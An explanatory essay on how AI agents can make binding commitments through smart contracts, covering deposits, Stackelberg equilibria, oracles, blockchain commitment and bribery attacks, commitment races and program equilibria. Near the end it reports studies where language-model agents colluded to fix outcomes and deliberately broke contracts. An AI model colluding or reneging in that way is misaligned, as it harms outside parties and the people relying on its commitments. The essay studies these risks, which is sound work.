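A proof can convince B that the supplier has enough stock, but B also needs to know whether A will reserve. A can tell B that it will, place a deposit that it loses if it doesn't reserve, or give up the ability to hold back. A smart contract can implement either of the last two options, and B can read the contract on the ledger.

### Saying, staking and removing

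Suppose A and B both know that conditions are good. If A only says that it will reserve, its payoffs stay the same. A still prefers to hold back if it thinks B is less than 3/4 likely to reserve. Holding back gives A 3 whatever B does, so falsely promising to reserve doesn't lower its payoff.

Now suppose A puts a deposit d into a smart contract that returns it only if A reserves. Holding back is then worth 3 − d. If p is the probability that B reserves, A does better by reserving when

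4p > 3 − d.

A deposit of 1 lowers the threshold from 3/4 to 1/2, and a deposit of 2 lowers it to 1/4. In the worst case, B holds back and A gets 0 by reserving, so d must be more than 3 for reserving to be better whatever B does. If the currency's smallest unit is 0.01, A needs to deposit at least 3.01.

If B knows about a deposit of this size, it expects A to reserve, so it reserves too. A gets 4 and recovers its deposit, and B does not have to deposit anything. If both agents deposited less than 3, reserving would be more attractive, but each would still hold back if it expected the other to.

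A can also hand the money for the order to a smart contract that can spend it only on the reservation, so A can no longer hold back.

| What A does | A's payoff from holding back | When A reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Says it will reserve | 3 | If B is at least 3/4 likely to reserve |
| Deposits 2 | 1 | If B is at least 1/4 likely to reserve |
| Deposits 3.01 | −0.01 | Whatever B does |
| Removes the option of holding back | None | Whatever B does |

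B needs to know more about A to rely on a deposit than to rely on A having removed the option of holding back. Suppose a rival company offers A 5 to hold back. With a deposit of 3.01, holding back is worth 3 + 5 − 3.01 = 4.99 to A, which is more than the 4 that A gets by reserving. B can see the deposit on the ledger but not the offer. If A has removed the option, the offer makes no difference.

### A contract as a cut in the game

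Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) describe a game as a tree in *Game theory on the blockchain*. At each branching point, one player chooses a branch, and each end point lists everyone's payoffs. Players who can see all earlier moves can solve the tree by working backwards from its ends, because at each point they can predict what the later players will choose. The result is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy at any point in the tree, even at points that play never reaches.

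A smart contract can contain almost any code, but the other players only need to know which moves it rules out. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach therefore treat a contract as a *cut* that deletes some of its owner's later moves. A cut must always leave the owner at least one move. If the owner cannot tell two points in the game apart, the cut must delete the same moves at both.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach treat the choice of cut as a move in the game. To give a player a contract, they add a branching point at the top of the tree, with one branch for every possible cut. Each branch leads to a copy of the game without the moves that cut deletes, and the players solve this larger tree backwards as usual.

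In their small example, the second player can give way, which yields 1 to the first player and −1 to itself. If it refuses, the first player chooses between an infinite loss for both and a milder outcome. Say the milder outcome gives each player 0. The first player has three possible contracts:

- Delete nothing. After a refusal, the first player would choose the milder outcome. The second player foresees this and refuses, so both get 0.
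- Delete the infinite loss. The second player again refuses, and both get 0.
- Delete the milder outcome. A refusal now leads to ruin, so the second player gives way and the first gets 1.

The first player chooses the third contract. Without it, a threat of mutual ruin would not be credible, because the first player would not want to carry it out. (*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) uses the same model to analyse attacks.)

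### One contract and two

A game devised by the economist Kyle Bagwell shows what a second contract can add. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both choose at once, the leader prefers C whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply to C is C, so each gets 4.

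If only the leader has a contract, it can delete C. The follower sees this and replies with S, and the leader gets 5. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to the strategy that serves it best once the follower replies in its own interest. It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described a dominant firm of this kind in 1934. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that giving one player a contract always produces the Stackelberg equilibrium with that player as leader. Being able to go first cannot hurt the leader in their model, because it can deploy a contract that deletes nothing. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) finds that a leader who can commit to a randomised strategy also does at least as well as in the simultaneous game.

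If the follower also has a contract, the leader's contract can depend on it. The leader's contract plays C if the follower has bound itself to S, and S otherwise. The follower gets 3 if it binds itself to S and at most 2 if it doesn't, so it binds itself and the leader gets 6. This is a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower's strategy. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that it corresponds to two contracts, with the leader choosing first.

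A conditional contract can help both A and B without either exploiting the other. A deploys a contract that reserves if B has bound itself to reserve, and otherwise holds back. B binds itself because it gets 4 if it does and 3 if it doesn't. A then gets 4 as well. If B never sees the contract, A still gets 3, whereas an unconditional commitment to reserve could have left it with 0.

The order of the contracts matters. If two agents deploy contracts that cannot react to each other, then in the model each contract makes the same cut whatever the other contains. The two AIs that each commit to demanding 60% of the same resource are in this position. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* predicts that agents will compete to be the leader.

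### Foreseeing other agents' contracts

These equilibria require each player to work out how the others will respond to every contract it might deploy. The number of possibilities grows very quickly. Suppose each of two players has ten choices between two moves. At each choice, a contract can delete one of the moves or neither, so each player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible cuts. If the first player's contract can specify a different cut for each cut the second player could make, the number of possible contracts has more than 280,000 digits.

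Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a faster method for finding the equilibrium when two players have contracts and everyone can see all earlier moves. It takes time proportional to the size of the game tree multiplied by its number of end points. The method lists the outcomes that the first player can bring about, including those that need the second player's cooperation if the first player can threaten the second with something worse.

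| Contracts | Can players see all earlier moves? | Difficulty of finding the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Efficient method known |
| 3 | Yes | In NP, and conjectured to be NP-complete |
| Any number | Yes | PSPACE-hard |
| 1 | No | NP-complete |
| k | No | At least as hard as level k of the polynomial hierarchy |

NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows a method that always solves them quickly. The *polynomial hierarchy* is a series of problem classes that starts with NP and is thought to get harder at each level. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in the hierarchy.

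Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove the result for one contract by building a game that imitates an electronic circuit. The contract owner's cut sets each input to true or false, the other players' choices act as the logic gates, and the owner gets 1 only if the circuit's output is true. Finding the best contract means finding inputs that make the output true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. With more contracts, the question becomes whether the first player has a cut such that, for every cut by the second, the third has a cut that makes the output true, and so on for each further contract.

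These are worst cases, and many small games are easy to solve. But B may read every contract on the ledger and still be unable to work out what the agents will do. The model also fixes the number and order of contracts in advance, whereas anyone can deploy a new contract on a public blockchain at any time.

Checking a contract can be much easier than finding the best one. In the one-contract circuit game, a player can check in time proportional to the size of the tree whether a proposed cut gives its owner the desired payoff. Agents may therefore do better to choose from a few standard contracts whose effects are well understood than to expect one another to find the best contract.

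### Seeing the commitment

Thomas Schelling held that a commitment helps its maker only if it is irreversible and the maker communicates it reliably to the other side (summarised in Huck and Müller, 1998, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*).

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even a small chance of error in observing the leader's move can remove the advantage of moving first. Suppose the follower in the game above receives a signal of the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has played S, it treats a signal of C as an error and still replies with S. The leader could then get 6 by switching to C, so both playing S is not an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is the one from the simultaneous game, where both play C and the leader gets 4. The follower ignores the signal.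 The same argument applies to any error rate, however small, that is not zero.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the advantage returns if players can randomise. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always replies to a signal of S with S, and replies to a signal of C with S about 49% of the time. Because the leader sometimes really does play C, a signal of C is as likely to be right as wrong, which gives the follower a reason to take it into account. The leader gets about 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Turocy finds that this game has a high-commitment equilibrium whenever the signal is right at least three-quarters of the time.

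The equilibrium in which commitment gives no advantage still exists, so the players might end up in that one or in the one close to full commitment. Van Damme and Hurkens give a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one close to full commitment. But Schlag (2001) reports that almost all of many different learning and evolutionary processes allow the one without an advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the analysis to many players. They show that at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a small amount of noise, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

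Huck and Müller had students play a similar game, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each error rate. Between the first round and the fifth, the number of leaders playing S rose from 13 to 19 with 1% errors and from 7 to 14 with 10% errors. Experienced players behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens suggested than as Bagwell's result implies, though noise made the leaders more hesitant at first.

### What a ledger contributes

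It is an equilibrium for A and B both to reserve even without a contract, so noise does not rule that outcome out. But noise can keep them in the worse equilibrium. If B is certain that A has not bound itself, B treats any notice of a commitment as an error and does not reserve, so A has no reason to bind itself.

A final entry on a ledger removes this doubt. Unless someone has stolen A's key, any contract B finds with A's signature is one that A deployed, so B reserves whenever it finds one. Even if B overlooks such contracts 1% of the time, A can expect 4 × 0.99 = 3.96 from binding itself to reserve, compared with 3 from holding back.

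In Bagwell's game, the leader is instead tempted to skip the commitment and hope the follower assumes the notice got lost. This is enough to undermine the commitment even if no notice is ever false. A ledger helps because a follower who receives no notice can search an up-to-date copy and confirm that the leader has deployed no contract, rather than having to guess whether a message went missing.

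The follower still has to make the effort to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action reduces the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe it. If the follower is already certain what the leader has done, it has no reason to look, and a leader who expects nobody to look has no reason to honour the commitment. The result is weaker for players who are not fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) also finds an equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how much payoff to give up for a more precise signal and the players can randomise. B could avoid the problem by checking A's contracts automatically before every order, provided A knows that B does so.

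### Actions outside the blockchain

A smart contract can rule out only the moves it controls. Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement*, point out that smart contracts can enforce payments in digital assets but not the actions people take in return. For example, a blockchain could record who owns a house but could not evict the people living there.

A smart contract cannot force A to reserve capacity through the supplier's ordinary website. A can still place a deposit, and Matsushima and Noda argue that fines are enough to deter people from breaking an agreement. But the contract then needs outside information about whether A reserved. If A wanted its deposit back when conditions turned out to be bad, the contract would need outside information about those conditions too.

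A contract can obtain such information only from an oracle. As Allen and colleagues explain, an oracle can show that data came from a particular source but not that the data is correct. For example, it might prove that the supplier's website listed a reservation by A, even if the supplier had entered the reservation by mistake.

Even proving the source takes some work. The protocol that secures ordinary websites does not sign the pages it delivers, so A could forge a page and claim that it came from the supplier. Allen and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this:

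- A committee of servers fetches the data independently and combines the results. This works if only a limited share of the servers, such as less than a third, is dishonest.
- A program in protected hardware fetches the data and attests to the result. Users then have to trust the hardware's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine.
- A and the oracle each hold part of the key for the connection to the website, so A cannot forge a page alone.
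- The oracle relays A's connection to the website. This is faster than splitting the key but more vulnerable to attacks on the network.

Manipulated data can trigger a smart contract even when the contract works exactly as written. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes a case in which a manipulated price led to the liquidation of loans.

### Letting the agents decide what happened

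A and B might instead report to the contract whether A reserved. If the contract would pay A's lost deposit to B, B could profit by falsely reporting that A had not. Destroying the deposit instead would remove that profit, but it would not by itself give B a reason to tell the truth.

*An impossibility theorem on truth-telling in fully decentralised systems* (2023) proves that without a trusted source, no system of reports can make telling the truth about a publicly observed event the only equilibrium. A contract has access only to the reports of the event. If it rewards everyone for agreeing that A reserved, it will reward them even if A did not. The contract may therefore return A's deposit even when A's failure to reserve is common knowledge among all the agents. The theorem does not rule out systems in which some agents have a further reason to tell the truth.

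Matsushima and Noda use this exception in their "digital court". After the agents act, each reports whether the others kept the agreement, and the contract fines those whom the majority finds guilty. It also fines agents whose reports disagree. Verdicts can take any value between 0 (innocent) and 1 (guilty). If a few agents may prefer honesty for its own sake, the others expect the average verdict to lean slightly towards the truth and shift their own verdicts to match. Each then expects the others to make this shift and so moves further, until only the true verdict remains.

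The share of honest agents can be arbitrarily small, but the other agents must believe that honest agents are more likely to be present than agents who prefer to lie. The design also assumes that the agents can verify who broke the agreement and do not otherwise care who gets fined. The basic version can still convict an innocent agent if too many liars take part, so Matsushima and Noda add further fines that give even liars a reason to report truthfully. Because the same court can enforce any agreement, outsiders who read its code cannot tell what the agents promised one another.

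Another approach is to have a larger group vote. Each voter stakes tokens on an answer and earns a reward for siding with the majority. Williams and Peterson (2019) object in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* that voters can talk beforehand and use smart contracts to make binding deals. Someone can therefore bribe a majority to lie, and the system will reward the liars for agreeing.

Williams and Peterson propose that future customers punish reporters who lie. Reporters own tokens that entitle them to a share of the fees for each question. Before paying for the next question, the customer removes the tokens of anyone who did not report the truth last time. If removed tokens become worthless, making the oracle give a false answer costs at least half the total value of the tokens. Reporters then have no reason to lie if their combined gain is smaller than that. With tokens worth 10 million,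 the oracle could safely decide questions on which the reporters together stand to gain less than 5 million.

Fees must be high enough to support the value of the tokens. Suppose the oracle settles bets of similar total size n times a year, and investors expect a yearly return of Y on their tokens. The fee, as a share of the bets, must then be more than 2Y/n. With monthly questions and an expected return of 30%, the fee must be more than 5%. Other people can bet on the oracle's answers without paying a fee, which makes lying more profitable but may add nothing to the tokens' value. Williams and Peterson call this the "parasite problem" and conjecture that no public oracle can solve it.

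This oracle also works only for facts that are already common knowledge among its users, such as an election result. Whether A reserved capacity with a private supplier is usually not common knowledge, and if it were, B would not need the oracle to find out.

Even a truthful oracle can discourage deals if its operator can take part in them. In *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, Galanis (2025) points out that blockchain users are anonymous, so an oracle's operator could bet on a fact that it will later report. If it is common knowledge that one trader always knows the true value of an asset, nobody else should accept a trade, because the other side may be that trader.

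A and B could avoid part of the problem by choosing a supplier that takes reservation fees on the blockchain. The contract could then pay A's fee itself and would not need an oracle to confirm the payment. The contract still could not check whether the supplier had kept the capacity free.

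## How binding commitments can be used against others

In the joint order, A's commitment also helps B, because both agents want to reserve together. When interests conflict, an agent can use a commitment to take what others would otherwise have kept. This often works only if the others know about the commitment.

### The vendor game

Landis and Schwartzbach, in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, describe vendors selling popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. A buyer who values a popsicle at 1 starts beside the first vendor. Each step to the next vendor multiplies the buyer's gain by a factor d. The vendors stand for the producers of upcoming blocks on a blockchain, and the buyer stands for a user who wants a transaction included soon. (MEV is the profit that block producers can make by choosing which transactions to include and in what order.)

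Let d be 0.9. Without commitments, competition drives the second vendor's price to 0, so the buyer can get 0.9 by walking one step. The first vendor can therefore charge no more than 0.1, which also leaves the buyer with 0.9.

Now suppose that everyone can deploy a contract. The first vendor commits first, and its contract can depend on all the others. It contains these rules:

- If any other vendor commits to a price other than 1, charge 0.
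- Otherwise, if the buyer has committed to buy here and make a separate payment of 1, charge 0.
- Otherwise, charge 1.

If another vendor undercuts, the first vendor gives its popsicle away and the buyer takes it, so the vendor that undercut sells nothing. The other vendors earn 0 whether or not they undercut, so they may as well charge 1. The buyer then gets 0 wherever it shops and may as well accept the first vendor's terms, which give the first vendor the whole surplus of 1.

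Agents who are indifferent have only a weak reason to comply, but small payments can give them a stronger one. The first vendor could ask the buyer for 0.98 and give 0.01 to another vendor chosen at random. Everyone would then do better by complying, and the first vendor would keep 0.97.

The buyer loses because the other vendors know about the contract. If they had never read it, the second vendor would still charge 0, the contract would make the first vendor give its popsicle away, and the buyer would get 1.

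### From theory to working contracts

In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach did not think anyone could deploy this attack yet, partly because most blockchains gave contracts too limited a set of instructions. They worried that later improvements would make it possible.

Some of what the attack requires has since become available. The attack needs a known order of vendors, and Oshitani and Drake (2025) proposed in *EIP-7917* that Ethereum calculate and store its schedule of upcoming block proposers in advance. Nethermind's *Our engineers played a key role in the Fusaka upgrade* lists this among the upgrade's changes. Block proposers can also promise users a particular outcome before a transaction reaches the ledger, and *BALs for Proposer Commitments* suggests ways to make such promises easier for contracts to check.

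Upgrades in March 2024 and May 2025 made it much cheaper for an Ethereum contract to check how validators, the participants who propose and vote on blocks, have behaved. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents working bribery contracts that use these changes. One pays validators to vote for the briber's branch of the chain and costs about $5 to deploy. If the briber is due to propose the next two blocks, it can remove a recent block for less than 0.09 ether in bribes, or about $334. By the paper's formula, a briber with almost no stake would need about 53% of the other validators to accept. Validators who accept lose none of their deposits, because the rules do not punish this kind of vote.

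These contracts pay for a signature and don't carry out the vendor attack, which requires the first vendor's contract to determine what price another contract commits its owner to. No program can determine this for every possible contract, but the first vendor could demand that the others deploy one exact piece of code, and its contract would then only have to check for that code.

An attacker may not need to pay a bribe. Ethereum validators earn part of their voting reward only if the next proposer includes their votes. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) describes how that proposer can announce in advance that it will include only votes that ignore the current block. A validator that disobeys loses about a quarter of its voting reward. If enough validators comply, the proposer replaces the block and earns about €170 extra. Soóki-Tóth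 and colleagues point out that validators have to trust the attacker to do as it says, whereas a bribery contract doesn't require that trust.

Sarenche and colleagues propose letting the next committee of voters, instead of a single proposer, decide which votes arrived on time. They estimate that this would make blocks about 14% larger. The change would remove the power that the threat relies on without limiting anyone's ability to make other commitments.

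### Games that commitments do not change

A game is *Stackelberg resilient* if giving agents the power to commit, in any order, creates no new equilibrium payoffs. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which no equilibrium payoffs may disappear either. The vendor game meets neither definition. When conditions are good, the joint order meets the first but not the second, because a commitment by A can rule out the equilibrium in which both agents hold back but creates no new equilibrium.

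Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers. In the first, the seller publishes the hash of a digital item, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item's hash with the published one.

Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 4 and each deposit is 5. In an honest sale, the buyer gains 6. But the seller can commit to sending the right item if the buyer commits to disputing it anyway, and the wrong item otherwise. If the buyer agrees, it gets the item but loses its deposit for making a false dispute, so it gains 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. If it refuses, it receives the wrong item and gets its money back, so it gains 0. The buyer therefore does better by agreeing.

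The seller earns 4 whether or not it makes this threat. The attack works only because Landis and Schwartzbach assume that an agent with equally good options picks the one that hurts others most. A seller that wanted only money would have no reason to carry it out.

In the second contract, the two sides pay deposits only if they have a dispute, and an oracle decides who was honest. With suitable deposits and an oracle that is right more often than wrong, this contract is fully resilient. A seller that forced a false dispute might lose it because the oracle made an error, so the threat isn't worth making.

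A game that is resilient to commitments by a given number of agents is also resilient to commitments by fewer, but not necessarily by more. Landis and Schwartzbach give a three-player game that two commitments can change but one can't. The third player can sometimes protect the victim by committing to a counter-threat, but only if it commits first rather than last.

Designers can check resilience efficiently for two players who see all earlier moves. In general, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

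### Contracts that B cannot see

A *side contract* is a contract that an agent deploys to act on its behalf in another game. Users of a smart contract on a real blockchain can deploy contracts of their own, but Landis and Schwartzbach argue in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023) that designers usually analyse a smart contract "in vitro", as if its users could do only what it provides for.

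Suppose A has deposited 3.01, which it loses if it holds back. The deposit is common knowledge, but B thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival company has secretly agreed to pay A 5 for holding back, which would outweigh the deposit. B therefore assigns a probability of at most 0.7 to A reserving, and also holds back.

If A has no such deal, it reserves to save its deposit and gets 0. It could have had 3 by never making the deposit, so B's suspicion has left it worse off. Before committing, A has to estimate how suspicious B is, even if A knows it has no such deal, because common knowledge of the contract doesn't give the agents common knowledge of each other's payoffs.

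B can search one ledger for other contracts that affect A, but it can't search every other ledger or see private agreements. A could disclose its other contracts, but B couldn't tell whether the list was complete.

Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) show in *DAO Decentralization* how well someone could hide a side contract. They built a prototype that buys votes in DAOs, which are organisations that run on smart contracts and make decisions by votes, usually weighted by members' token holdings. The DAOs are on Ethereum, but the prototype runs in protected hardware on another blockchain. It keeps the sellers' participation secret and pays them only if they vote as instructed.

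Austgen and colleagues did not consider large-scale bribery a current threat in 2023, because in many DAOs a few large holders had control. They prove that the risk rises as control becomes more widely spread. Open markets for votes already exist, and *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes one called Paladin Lending.

A larger deposit gives some protection. To make A reserve whatever B does, despite an offer of 5, the deposit would have to be more than 8. But B doesn't know how much a rival might offer, so it can't be sure what deposit would be enough. This uncertainty doesn't matter if A gives up the option of holding back altogether.

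### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that judge actions purely by their consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, and will sometimes do so too early, with disastrous results. Such agents give way to commitments that others have already made, so each wants to commit first.

Suppose A and B have 10 to divide. Each can commit to demanding 6 before learning what the other has done, or wait. An agent that waits accepts whatever a committed partner leaves. The table gives A's payoff first.

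| | B waits | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
| A commits | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

If B commits with probability q, A does better by committing when

6(1 − q) > 5(1 − q) + 4q,

which means that q is less than 1/5. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits a fifth of the time. They clash in one case in 25 and average 4.8 each.

A larger demand makes the race much worse. If each agent can commit to demanding 9, leaving the other 1, then in the corresponding equilibrium each commits four-fifths of the time. They clash in 64% of cases and average only 1.8 each. Both would gain if neither could commit. In other equilibria, one agent commits and the other waits, but each would rather be the one that commits.

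*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* suggests that agents might also try to win by disrupting the network so that a mediator never receives their rivals' commitments.

B can discourage greedy demands by sometimes refusing them. If B accepts a demand for 6 only 80% of the time, A can expect 4.8 from making it, less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. But A has to know B's policy before committing, and B loses 4 each time it refuses. The two must also have similar ideas of fairness, because if A sincerely thinks 6 is its fair share, they may both keep refusing.

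A compulsory waiting period could prevent some clashes. Each commitment would appear on the ledger but would not bind until the period ended, so agents that saw their demands were incompatible could withdraw before then. But nobody could rely on a commitment during the wait, and each agent might still hold out for the other to withdraw.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default action. If the defaults would lead to a bad outcome and both programs accept the same improvement, they carry out the improvement instead. Otherwise, each keeps to its default.

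Making a clash less costly helps if the agents would have chosen the same defaults anyway, but it can also encourage them to take more risks. Suppose two demands for 6 now lead to 3 each instead of 0. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each now commits half the time, and their average falls from 4.8 to 4.5. An outcome of 5 each would avoid this loss, but the agents would have to agree on that equal split in advance.

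The 2025 essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that agents could resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Its author then reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the solution might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

### The case for and against more power to commit

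Some results support giving AI agents more power to commit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents that could choose whether to bind themselves to plans they had proposed. In tasks where the agents' interests partly conflicted, these agents learned faster and earned higher returns than agents trained with the other methods tested.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a future with many powerful AI systems and no authority able to enforce rules on them. With reliable commitments, these systems could avoid the arms races and mutual monitoring that countries engage in because they cannot bind themselves to peace. But commitments would also make threats more practical, which could destroy value for almost any set of goals.

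Ledgers make it easy to deliver a threat. If B must go through a long verification process before it can believe A's threat, B can refuse. But if everyone knows that B's software checks A's contracts before each order, A can post a threat and be confident that B will receive it. These checks let B benefit from A's useful commitments, but they also expose it to harmful ones.

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* reports that agents have learned to propose contracts that give the proposer nearly all the gains from cooperation. Their partners accept because a tiny gain is better than none. Common knowledge of such a contract helps the two sides coordinate but doesn't make the division fairer.

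Agents can also use commitments to cooperate at other people's expense. In their work on side contracts, Landis and Schwartzbach describe users bidding for space in the next block. One user's contract secures a place for its own transaction at almost no cost and forces the others to enter a lottery for the remaining space. The users benefit as a group, while the miners lose income. The attack works if the highest-value transactions are not worth much more than those in the middle.

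Two suppliers could fix prices in a similar way, each putting up a deposit that it loses if it sells below an agreed price. Each could then stop worrying that the other would undercut it, and their customers would pay more. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which agents built on language models colluded when they had an incentive or a channel for it. Chan and colleagues warn that better cooperation among agents could harm people outside the cooperating group, such as those less able to use the technology.

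On a public ledger, customers and regulators could at least find the suppliers' contract. The suppliers could avoid this with a hidden side contract, or a "digital court" like Matsushima and Noda's, whose code does not reveal what its users promised. A ban on contracts that depend on other agents' contracts would block the vendor attack, but it would also block A's harmless promise to reserve if B has bound itself to do the same.

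### Getting out of a commitment

An agent that cannot withdraw a commitment must keep it even if it turns out to be a mistake. If A has given up the option of holding back and conditions turn bad, A gets 0 instead of 3. A bug can do more harm. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract, and took ether then worth about $60 million. Ethereum's community changed the blockchain's rules to undo the damage, and the blockchain split in two. Anyone who relies on an irrevocable contract is therefore also relying on the community not to change the rules again to reverse its effects.

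An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it must leave enough time for the entry to become final and for B to read it and act. An Ethereum commitment that lasted 30 minutes would have been useless to B during the finality delay of 12 May 2023, which lasted almost an hour. A short expiry also weakens threats, because the victim may be able to wait them out.

The contract could instead release A in stated cases, such as when an oracle reports that conditions have turned bad. B needs only a 3/4 chance that A will reserve, so it can accept an oracle that wrongly releases A up to 25% of the time when conditions are good, even if A always holds back once released.

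A's own judgement is a much weaker condition for release. If A could release itself whenever it judged that circumstances had changed, B would have little reason to rely on the commitment. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents built on language models often broke contracts that did not bind them, even when the terms were easy to meet. In a preliminary analysis, 93.6% of breaches by customers were deliberate. One supplier agent stopped performing once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

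An arbitrator could handle situations that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. But B would then have to trust the arbitrator's judgement, and someone might use a side contract to bribe the arbitrator as easily as to bribe A. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a central system that would verify whether other AI systems intended to keep their commitments. Such a system would need far more computing power than the systems it checked, and might cost more than the commitments were worth.

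A cap on deposits limits how much an agent can lose through an error, but it also limits how much B can rely on the deposit. If A has deposited d and is sure that B will reserve, a rival can buy A off with any offer above d + 1. With a cap of 2, an offer of 3.01 would be enough.

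## What agents can gain by disclosing code or private information

If B could read the program that decides for A, it would have less need for A's deposits and be less at risk from secret side contracts. A's program could also read B's, and each program could choose its action based on the other's code.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program and a computer runs them all. Because a program is also a file, other programs can read it before choosing an action. The players are in a *program equilibrium* if none of them could do better by submitting a different program.

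His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two users each decide whether to open their private disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 3 if both open it and 1 if neither does. A user who alone keeps it closed gets 4, and the other gets 0. Keeping it closed pays more whatever the other user does. But both users can submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

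The two files match, so both programs cooperate and each user gets 3. A user who submits anything else breaks the match and gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, so letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

In the joint order, A's contract commits it to reserve only if B has bound itself to reserve. A matching program would serve the same purpose.

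A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. Tennenholtz proves that, for any number of players, program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary, as long as nobody gets less than its threat point. Each program contains the agreed actions and a punishment for every player. If one player's program differs from the rest, the other programs punish that player.

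### Cooperating without an exact match

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the name CliqueBot for a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs defect against each other if one file contains an extra space. The paper compares a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but only those known in advance.

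They propose FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each seems to be waiting for the other. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It applies to proof systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can prove S itself. The argument for two FairBots, which may be written in different programming languages, goes as follows:

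1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second finds it and cooperates. The same holds the other way round.
2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, both do cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

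FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if its proof system proves only true statements. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two such FairBots still cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with a computer-checked proof.

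Small changes to such a program can have surprising effects. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when this limited FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because the mirror image would then defect even though FairBot had proved that the mirror image cooperates. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates, which leaves the mirror image's owner with a payoff of 0.

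Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proofs may be infeasible when a large neural network makes the decision. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what the opponent does. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this loop by cooperating without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent plays against it and copies that action.

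If ε is 0.05, two such programs run an average of 19 nested simulations before one cooperates outright. Each earlier program copies that choice, so both cooperate. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets a payoff of 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

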